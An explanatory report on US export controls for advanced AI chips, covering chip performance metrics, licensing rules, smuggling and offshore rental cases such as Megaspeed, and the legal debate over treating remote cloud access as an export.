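# Regulating AI infrastructure operators through licensing and export controls

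## AI chips, clouds and export licenses: the background

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, mainly to keep the most powerful chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

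Export controls developed around shipments, where a government can require a license before chips leave the country. But once chips are in a data center, people elsewhere, including in a third country, can use them over a network. This is called remote access. A government that wants to control it has to deal with infrastructure operators, the companies that own or run the data centers and clouds in which others use AI chips.

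### What the United States has restricted since 2022

The official case for the controls is military. The first rule in the series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cited the resources China had put into modernizing its armed forces, including its strategy of "military-civil fusion". A year later, BIS (2023) explained that models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and logistics, and run surveillance. Chips are also easier to control than models, because training a large model takes thousands of them, few companies can make them, and nobody can copy a chip like a file. The standing objection is that foreign products, including Chinese ones, will fill the gap. When a member of Congress passed on that warning from a constituent, BIS replied that it shared the concern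 about putting American products at a disadvantage, but it still extended the controls.

The 2022 rule added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the US list of controlled goods. It also restricted items meant for supercomputers in China. The 2023 rule closed gaps that had appeared within a year. BIS had learned that some chips just outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it changed how it measured chips. It had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. It therefore extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere if they or their ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia,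 Iran and North Korea. In the same document, BIS asked cloud companies what know-your-customer duties it might impose on them.

Since then, US policy has both loosened and tightened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. In January 2026 BIS made it possible to license exports of stronger chips to China. Records from a House committee list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though EconoTimes (2026), reporting on those records,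 notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In November 2026 BIS tightened controls again with the remote access rule, which covers data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

### From the chip maker to the tenant

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore. The company owns the data center's 4,000 chips, each about as powerful as Nvidia's H100. One of its customers is a company registered in Singapore.

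Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The economist Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the market for renting US chips in Southeast Asia.

Up to six kinds of company stand between the design of a chip and the person who uses it:

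| Company | Hardware | Contract | What it sees of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Holds the chips until it sells them | With server makers and some large buyers | Only what its buyers report |
| Server maker | Holds the servers until delivery | With the data center owner or cloud provider | A delivery address |
| Data center owner | Houses the servers and may own them | With cloud providers, or directly with tenants | Visitors to the building, power consumption |
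| Cloud provider | Owns or leases the servers | With tenants and resellers | Accounts, payments, logins |
| Reseller | Usually none | Buys capacity from a provider and sells it on | The tenant's name and payments |
| Tenant | Usually none | With the provider or the reseller | Its own staff and its own customers |

One company can fill several of these roles. The Johor operator is both data center owner and cloud provider, as the largest American cloud companies often are. In other cases, the roles are divided among more companies than the table suggests. In guidance for a program that approved data centers in advance, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the computing hardware, protect it from network intruders, and use it.

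Regulators have trouble identifying who uses the chips because the companies that handle them have addresses and serial numbers but may never learn who runs software on them. A reseller that never handles the chips may be the only firm that has the tenant's name. Even the tenant may not be the final user, since the Singapore company can give its passwords to a parent company's engineers in another country or resell the capacity it has rented.

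### What a customer can rent

"Cloud" covers several kinds of deal, and the operator's view of its customer varies a good deal among them.

In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents only space, electricity, cooling and a locked cage. The data center operator can meter the power and count the machines coming in, but it has no account on the servers and no ordinary way to see what they run. For export control, colocation is the closest arrangement to a plain sale of chips, because the customer owns the hardware and someone has to ship it to them.

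In "bare metal" service, the customer rents a whole server and installs its own operating system. The provider still owns the machine. It knows which account has which machine and for how long, and it can monitor the volume of network traffic, but it normally runs no software inside the customer's system.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can host many of them. The provider runs the software that divides the server, so it controls and can record what each customer gets. NVIDIA says an H100 can be split into as many as seven separate instances, so a single chip could serve seven customers. The H100 also offers "confidential computing", which seals off a customer's data and programs while they run, so an operator that sells this feature gives up some of its ability to inspect them.

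In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out machines, whole or virtual, and the customer runs its own software on them. With a hosted model, the customer instead sends questions to a model that the provider has installed and pays for the answers. The provider chooses the software and can log the requests unless it has promised not to. It can therefore know a lot about how the model is used but little about who is using it, since the user may be a customer of an app built on the model.

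Suppose the Singapore company rents 1,000 of the Johor chips as whole machines. The operator knows which account is renting them, for how many hours, and how large the electricity bill is, but it cannot easily tell whether the machines are training a new model or using an existing one to answer shoppers' questions.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, the US rules use a single number for a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

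TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of these steps. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their datasheets. Anyone who starts from a datasheet figure has that factor already and need only multiply by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it evens things out between calculations at different precision, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

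For the main version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. The rules count only dense calculations, without the shortcut, and a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) states that the dense rates are half the listed ones. So:

1,979 ÷ 2 ≈ 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

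At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast as at 16 bits, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP. At 64 bits it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300, but the chip is rated by its highest TPP.

The H100's TPP is easy to miscalculate. Someone who forgets to halve the sparse figure, or who doubles a datasheet figure that already includes the factor of 2, gets about 31,700. The error can matter because BIS's January 2026 path for licensed sales to China is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the H100's correct TPP is under that limit.

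A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the top control category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also be in the top category if its "performance density", or performance relative to chip area, is high enough. BIS added this test so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining a larger number of small chips. Another category covers some chips in between, and the rule excludes chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

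TPP also adds up across chips, and applicants for a license must state the total for their shipment, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The Johor operator's 4,000 chips come to roughly 63 million. TPP measures capacity, so an idle chip has the same TPP as a busy one. It does not account for memory, which can slow a fast processor, so the January 2026 rule separately limits how quickly a chip can move data to and from its memory.

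### How an export license works

Whether a transaction needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

Every controlled item has a classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and components that contain the most powerful of these chips fall under 4A090. Some products also fit an older entry on the list, such as one for encryption equipment. BIS added sub-entries ending in ".z" to these older entries so that the chip controls still apply to those products.

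Destination is where the item goes. Under the 2023 rule a chip needed a license for the countries in three groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5), apart from some close US partners that also appear in them. Malaysia and Singapore were not covered. They are now: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is the text of the remote access rule, requires a license for chips going to either country, or to Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports. (Readers who look the rule up will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where they expect "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

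An export can require a license because of who the user is, regardless of the destination. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor needed a license for H100s, but a Malaysian-owned company nearby did not.

An end-use control requires a license because of how someone will use the item. Most of these controls depend on what the seller knows. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with controls based on the item itself, which a company can violate unknowingly.

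US export controls cover three kinds of movement. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a movement from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If the Johor operator sold servers to a firm in Jakarta, that would be a reexport, while a sale to a firm in Kuala Lumpur would be an in-country transfer. US rules can also apply to a chip that was made abroad with US technology and has never been in the United States.

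When an export needs a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. This was the 2023 policy for most destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. In a case-by-case review, BIS weighs the facts without presuming either outcome. The policy also affects whether exporters apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China in January, and BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

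The January rule's conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States and require an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, but it still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted them for one in Johor.

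Whether the Johor operator's supplier needed an export license depends largely on the date of purchase. If the 4,000 chips arrived in 2024, the supplier needed no license to ship them to Malaysia, provided that the operator had no parent company in a D:5 country and the supplier knew of no forbidden use. The same order placed today would need a license. The Singapore customer is not the buyer in either case, and it may have signed up long after the chips were running.

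## Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies have had two main ways to use restricted AI chips without an export license. They can obtain chips smuggled into China, or they can rent chips in data centers abroad over a network. US law has treated the two very differently, although news reports often conflate them.

### Diversion, rental and the case between them

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination or user without the required authorization. In an offshore rental, the chips stay in the data center where the seller delivered them, and a company from another country uses them remotely.

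Suppose the Singapore company renting 1,000 chips in Johor has a parent company in Shanghai. If the operator sends those chips to the parent, that is diversion. In 2024 the supplier could ship them to Malaysia without a license, but sending them from there to China is a reexport, which requires one.

If the chips stay in Johor and the parent's engineers log in from Shanghai, only data crosses the border. For years BIS treated such rentals as outside its rules, except for some military and weapons uses. The remote access rule now requires licenses for large rentals.

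In a third case, between these two, the Chinese company's foreign subsidiary owns the chips. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary buys the 1,000 chips from the operator and leaves them in the same racks, and the engineers in Shanghai do the same work over the same cable. The sale has needed a license since November 2023 because the buyer's parent has its headquarters in China. A sale without a license is diversion, even though the servers stay where they are.

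Whether a sale was legal also depends on its date. Before the 2023 rule took effect, a Chinese company's subsidiary could buy these chips for use in Malaysia without a license. A Chinese-owned data center in Johor may therefore hold restricted chips lawfully, and a report that a Chinese company "has" Nvidia chips abroad is not by itself evidence of a violation. Identifying a violation requires knowing who owns the chips, where they are and when the seller delivered them.

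### Megaspeed

Outsiders have had great trouble answering those questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, founded in 2023. According to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026), citing Malaysia's trade ministry, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and installs them in rented data centers. So Megaspeed's group owned and ran the chips in other companies' buildings.

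The best evidence about the users comes from internal records that Reuters obtained, covering 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) points out that this total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer.

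Some of the purchases line up with the Alibaba contracts. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. The price was $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, which is what one would expect for a full rack of 72 chips. Among the Alibaba entries is a $1.1 billion agreement for an extra 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for dense calculations at 16 bits, and

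249 × 180 = 44,820.

Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 modules. Matches this exact are unlikely to be chance. Speedmatrix probably ordered these machines to rent them to Alibaba, which would make the deal a rental and not smuggling, at least on paper. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled, who ended up using the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licenses that the deals may have required. It found no record of hardware reaching China.

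The deposits make the ownership less clear. Two entries from March 2025 concern refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, though AsiaOne describes the smaller one as an order. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, more than Speedmatrix's basic price for a GB300 rack a few months later. If the systems were similar racks, the tenant was depositing roughly their full price. Apex would have needed a license to receive the chips itself, but it could rent them from a company without a Chinese parent. It is less clear how far that distinction holds when the tenant's money pays for the machines, especially as the 2023 rules also aimed to stop shipments of chips that others acquired on a Chinese company's behalf.

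Several governments have also looked into whether anyone diverted Megaspeed's chips. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) cites reports that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Singapore's police are investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Malaysia is also checking for illegal reexports.

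The US Commerce Department began its own investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Yet Speedmatrix's order for the 249 racks is dated July. The supplier was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US blacklisted in 2023. The order shows a weakness in relying on the chip maker, whose customers may keep dealing with a company it has cut off, though without proof of delivery it does not show that Nvidia's ban failed.

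Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Blackwell chips were in use at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that the equipment included a GB300 rack. A GB300 is far too powerful to qualify for BIS's January 2026 path for licensed sales to China, so its presence is strong evidence that somebody diverted it, but much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The GB300 order in Megaspeed's records went to a different company, Aivres. Shuoyao, the Chinese company that pledged the rack as security for a loan, described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

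US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have obtained them through smuggling and used them remotely by renting computing power from data centers abroad. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority," a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Smuggling violates the controls, whereas renting has generally been legal because the chips never enter China. Licensing data center operators could address renting by requiring them to verify who their customers are.

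On November 23 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a license to receive US technology. BIS cited the "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS can list a company on this basis without proving that a single chip reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told AFP that the claims about it lack verifiable evidence, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026). Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

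### Rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

The chips' location is not in dispute in three other reported cases, none of which required smuggling. The Wall Street Journal reported the Indonesian rental in November 2025 and the Malaysian plan in early 2026. The Financial Times reported the Japanese rental in December 2025.

| Country | Who owns and runs the chips | Who uses them | Reported size |
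|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, a telecommunications company | INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai | 32 racks, or about 2,300 Blackwell chips |
| Japan | Datasection, a Tokyo data company that moved into AI data centers | Tencent, through an intermediary | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips |
| Malaysia | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian cloud company | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | About 500 racks, or 36,000 Blackwell chips, planned |

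The Indonesian case is the easiest to trace. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the server maker that also supplied Speedmatrix. Aivres built them into 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 chips in total, and sold the racks to Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech was already lined up as the customer.

Under the 2023 rule, sellers needed no license to supply any of the three operators, as long as none had a parent company in a D:5 country. INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance, which are all headquartered in China, would have needed a license to buy the same chips, but not to rent them unless an end-use control applied. Calling these deals a "loophole" is a fair criticism of the rule, but it implies that they were lawful.

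Rentals can also be large and long-term. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips are nine times the Johor operator's whole stock, and Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed was to run until March 2028. For a company that replaces its chips every few years, a contract that long is close to ownership.

The Japanese case involved an intermediary. If an operator signs its contract with a reseller, its records may contain no Chinese name even though a Chinese company uses most of its chips. The operator may know who the user is, or it may have deliberately not asked, and a regulator could not tell which from the contract alone.

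### A prosecution in Singapore

Most smuggling allegations never reach a court. One group of cases that did began with an anonymous tip about servers passing through Singapore. According to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025), the servers had come from the United States and went on to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether they had stayed there.

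Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026, then added charges against them and four companies that July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the accusations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three of the four people allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that companies in the Aperia Group, which they helped run, would be the end users of servers they were buying. The other allegedly told Super Micro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold its servers and lease them out. Prosecutors say these statements were false.

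The record therefore covers the alleged buyers and their promises, but not the people who eventually ran and used the servers. That gap may not matter for the server charges, which come under Singapore's own fraud law and carry up to 20 years in prison. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The offense is deceiving the supplier, so prosecutors can make their case without tracing every server to its final destination. This also means that convictions would not by themselves establish that the servers ended up in China.

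The alleged lie to Super Micro also shows how smugglers can pose as rental companies. A buyer who promises to keep servers and lease them out is describing an ordinary cloud business, so at the time of sale a supplier would see much the same paperwork from an honest operator in Johor as from a company that planned to ship the servers onward.

American prosecutors can charge the export violation itself. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Speedmatrix's recorded orders for servers with these types of chips work out to about $30,000 per chip, assuming the usual eight chips per server. At that price, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips.

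### How many chips

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate rests on indirect evidence, including press reports of particular deals, and on judgments about how much smuggling goes unseen.

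Even the bottom of that range is two and a half times the Johor operator's stock, and the median is 35 times. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling goes well beyond a few suitcases of chips. But the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate is a poor basis for judging whether enforcement has improved from one year to the next. It also can't show how many of the chips ended up together in clusters large enough to train a leading model.

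In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 140,000. It covers several years instead of one, and it measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

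Both estimates also depend on telling smuggled chips from rented ones, and Megaspeed's orders show how much this can change the count. Its largest listed orders for H100 and H200 servers come to 6,516 machines, or about 52,000 chips at eight per server. The 249 GB300 racks add about 18,000, for a total of some 70,000 chips. That is half of the think tank's median for the whole of 2024, though Megaspeed's orders are spread over two years. An analyst would count all of these chips as smuggled if they assumed the chips went to China, but none if they assumed Alibaba rented them in Malaysia. The public evidence does not rule out either assumption.

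There is less evidence about rented chips. The three cases in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia involve roughly 53,000 Blackwell chips, if Tencent has nearly all of Datasection's. The two large deposits at Megaspeed cover 615 and 440 systems. If each system is a rack of 72 chips, they hold between 44,000 and 76,000 chips, depending on whether one entry replaces part of the other or adds to it. The total is about 100,000 to 130,000 chips. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so together they would have more computing power than 200,000 H100s.

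This is a tally of contracts and plans, and it could be too high or too low. Some of the chips may never have arrived, or may have gone to other customers. But the tally includes only deals that journalists discovered, and it leaves out older chips and everything that Chinese companies rent from the large American clouds. It does suggest that rental is of the same order of magnitude as smuggling, and that a policy aimed only at smugglers would miss a large part of the computing power that Chinese companies get from restricted chips.

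Payments are another rough measure. Reuters found that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne. This shows how much Alibaba was willing to commit, but not how much computing it received, since an advance payment may be refundable and Megaspeed's records include a $50 million refund.

### What an operator could stop

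An operator is in a good position to stop a rental because it is a party to the contract, controls the accounts, and can refuse a customer or limit how many chips the customer gets. If the Johor operator learned about the parent company in Shanghai, it could close the account the same afternoon, and the 1,000 chips would still be in Johor. The main argument for preferring rental to smuggling, or even to licensed sales, is that access that continues only from month to month gives the United States some leverage. But closing the account will not bring back a model that the customer has already trained and copied to Shanghai.

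Diversion, by contrast, often happens before any operator is involved. If the allegations in Singapore are true, the deception took place when the servers were bought, and the companies best placed to detect it were Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Requiring data centers to check their tenants does nothing about servers that never reach a data center, or that reach one only in China.

An honest operator that owns its installed chips can refuse to sell them or ship them away. A colocation landlord has less control because its tenants can normally remove their servers, though it would notice the empty racks. The landlords of Speedmatrix's rented data centers could presumably tell investigators which machines arrived and which left.

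Rules for operators are weakest when the operator is the smuggler. A company that plans to send its chips to China will not report the shipments, however detailed its reporting duties. Someone else then has to check that the chips are still where they should be, either in person or electronically.

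## What counts as an export: chips, software and remote access

The EAR apply to items, which can be physical goods, software or "technology", which in these rules means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Renting out computing power is a service rather than an item, so a government that wants to license a rental has to connect it to an item that someone exported or transferred, or pass a new law.

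### Chips

For a chip, the export is the shipment. Whether the EAR apply to the chip is a separate question from whether anyone needs a license, though news reports often merge the two. Latham & Watkins' law firm guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) lists the items subject to the EAR, including everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign goods with enough US content or made with US technology. On that basis, the Johor operator's 4,000 chips stay subject to the EAR until someone scraps them.

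A license requirement also requires an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A change of user or use counts as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chips. If the chips stay in the same racks with the same user and the same use, no license is required, although BIS still has jurisdiction over them.

### The software that runs the chips

An AI chip needs software to work. A driver lets the server's operating system communicate with the chip, and firmware runs inside the chip and starts it up. Compilers translate programs into the chip's instructions, and libraries supply ready-made routines for common calculations. CUDA is Nvidia's collection of compilers, libraries and other tools for programming its chips.

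The export control entries written specifically for AI chips cover less of this software than one might expect. Entry 4D090, for example, covers software for developing or producing the computers in 4A090, while CUDA is software for using them. Software for use can still come under the EAR in other ways, often through the encryption entries, some of which have ".z" sub-entries for software as well as hardware. The remote access rule applies to "associated software and technology" as well as to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether a driver or library needs a license therefore depends on its own classification, which may differ from the chip's.

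Most published software is exempt from the controls. Software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Open-source tools such as PyTorch, which many AI developers use to build models, generally qualify, as does the part of Nvidia's Linux driver that the company released as open source in 2022. CUDA is a harder case because anyone can download it for free, but Nvidia's terms restrict redistribution of most of it.

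Even software that remains under the EAR is hard to keep from people who can download it anonymously. Law360's *BIS Says Anonymous Downloads Don't Violate EAR* reports that BIS said in an advisory opinion that software companies are not liable under the EAR for anonymous downloads from sanctioned countries. To keep CUDA from one operator, a supplier would have to require everyone to log in before downloading it, and a single customer could still leak a copy.

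If the US government told Nvidia to stop supplying software to the Johor operator, the operator would lose updates, which fix faults and security holes and sometimes make the same chips faster. But its installed versions would keep working, so it could continue renting out H100s. It would need newer software to run a new generation of chips, but those chips already require a license.

License keys give a supplier somewhat more control. Some of Nvidia's business software, including the kind that divides a chip among several virtual machines, regularly checks for a valid license and slows down without one. Losing the license would hurt an operator that sells virtual machines more than one that rents out whole servers. In December 2024 BIS wrote into the EAR that a key that unlocks or renews the use of hardware or software needs the same authorization as the product itself. If a key expires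 every year, BIS can therefore make a new licensing decision at each renewal, which it can't do after an ordinary chip sale.

Technical support may matter more. Large clusters break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a job on the Singapore company's 1,000 chips would stop about every two days. An experienced operator can handle most failures alone, but it will sometimes need the manufacturer's engineers and will certainly need spare parts. Non-public technical advice can count as an export of technology, and replacement chips are controlled goods.

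Open alternatives can replace only part of Nvidia's software. Programmers can avoid much of CUDA by using open compilers and libraries, but on an Nvidia chip these still depend on firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed, and usually on its driver. AMD's largely open-source ROCm is for AMD's own chips, so it would help an operator change suppliers but would not keep 4,000 H100s running.

The one recent trial of a software cutoff involved different software, the programs used to design chips. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers of these programs that they needed licenses to sell to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July. Six weeks was too short to show how long Chinese customers could have managed with the copies they had. Withholding software looks like a weak way to stop an operator from using chips it already has, but a better threat against an operator that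 depends on the supplier's keys or wants help with its next cluster.

### The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS first set out its position on remote access long before AI chips became a concern. In October 2008 a company asked whether the EAR applied to "grid" and cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that the service of providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user.

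The opinion had limits, though people often cite it as exempting clouds from export control altogether. If a provider sent a customer software for connecting to its service, that was an export unless the software was publicly available. Non-public manuals and instructions counted as technology. US persons (citizens, residents and companies) also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider without proof could still need a license. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers that training AI models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes could trigger controls of this kind.

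Otherwise BIS put few duties on the provider. The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It was also not the exporter of what customers produced on its machines, because the customer got the main benefit from sending the results abroad. A customer outside the United States could not be the "exporter" either, since the EAR reserved that term for a person in the country, and BIS did not say who the exporter was in that case.

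BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers programs that customers use online without downloading them. The agency reasoned that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government agencies could therefore use certain encryption programs on a US server even though sending them the same programs might have required a license.

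Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist view of software exports". A foreign user of an online photo editor can do the same things as someone who has installed it, with a slight lag. The blog also noted that the opinion did not cover sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers. A US company that lets someone in Iran use its hosted program may be exporting a service under sanctions law, even if it exports no software under the EAR. American law can therefore restrict services when Congress has authorized an agency to do so.

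The no-download condition can also fail without the customer noticing. The National Law Review warned in 2014 that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's own computer to make the service run faster, which is an export of software. A customer with full control of a rented bare-metal server can copy files off it. If the Singapore company sent a controlled library from its Johor machines to Shanghai, it would be reexporting the library, even though the chips stayed in Johor.

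The new rule "materially narrows" the position in these opinions but does not entirely overturn it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's list of advisory opinions still included the 2009 opinion in August 2026.

### The argument that renting equals exporting

Congressman Josh Gottheimer put the case against the old position in one sentence when he introduced a cloud bill in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes him as saying that adversaries dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". Written out, the argument has three premises:

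1. The controls on AI chips exist to keep certain users from getting large amounts of computing power.
2. A company that rents chips gets the same computing power as one that owns them.
3. The law should treat two transactions alike if they give the same user the thing that the controls are meant to deny.

It follows that a company that needs a license to buy chips should need one to rent them.

The first premise is mostly true, since BIS has justified the controls by what people can do with the computing power. But the owner of a physical chip can also take it apart to study it, resell it, or install it in a military building with no outside connection. A tenant in Johor can't do any of these things, so a rental transfers less than a sale even when the calculations are identical.

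The second premise depends on how long the rental lasts. If the Singapore company rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, it gets 720,000 chip-hours. If it buys them and runs them for five years, it gets about 43.8 million, roughly 60 times as many. A month may still be enough to train a particular model, so the premise is close to true for a training run, but renting and owning differ considerably for a service that has to answer users' questions every day for years.

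The amount of computing power Chinese companies rent also matters, since a small leak would hardly justify rewriting the law. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents and calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent. That implies a base of around 1.1 million without the rentals. The 670,000 figure is an estimate from incomplete evidence and is more than three times the total from the press cases and large Megaspeed deposits, but even half as much would be a large gap in the controls.

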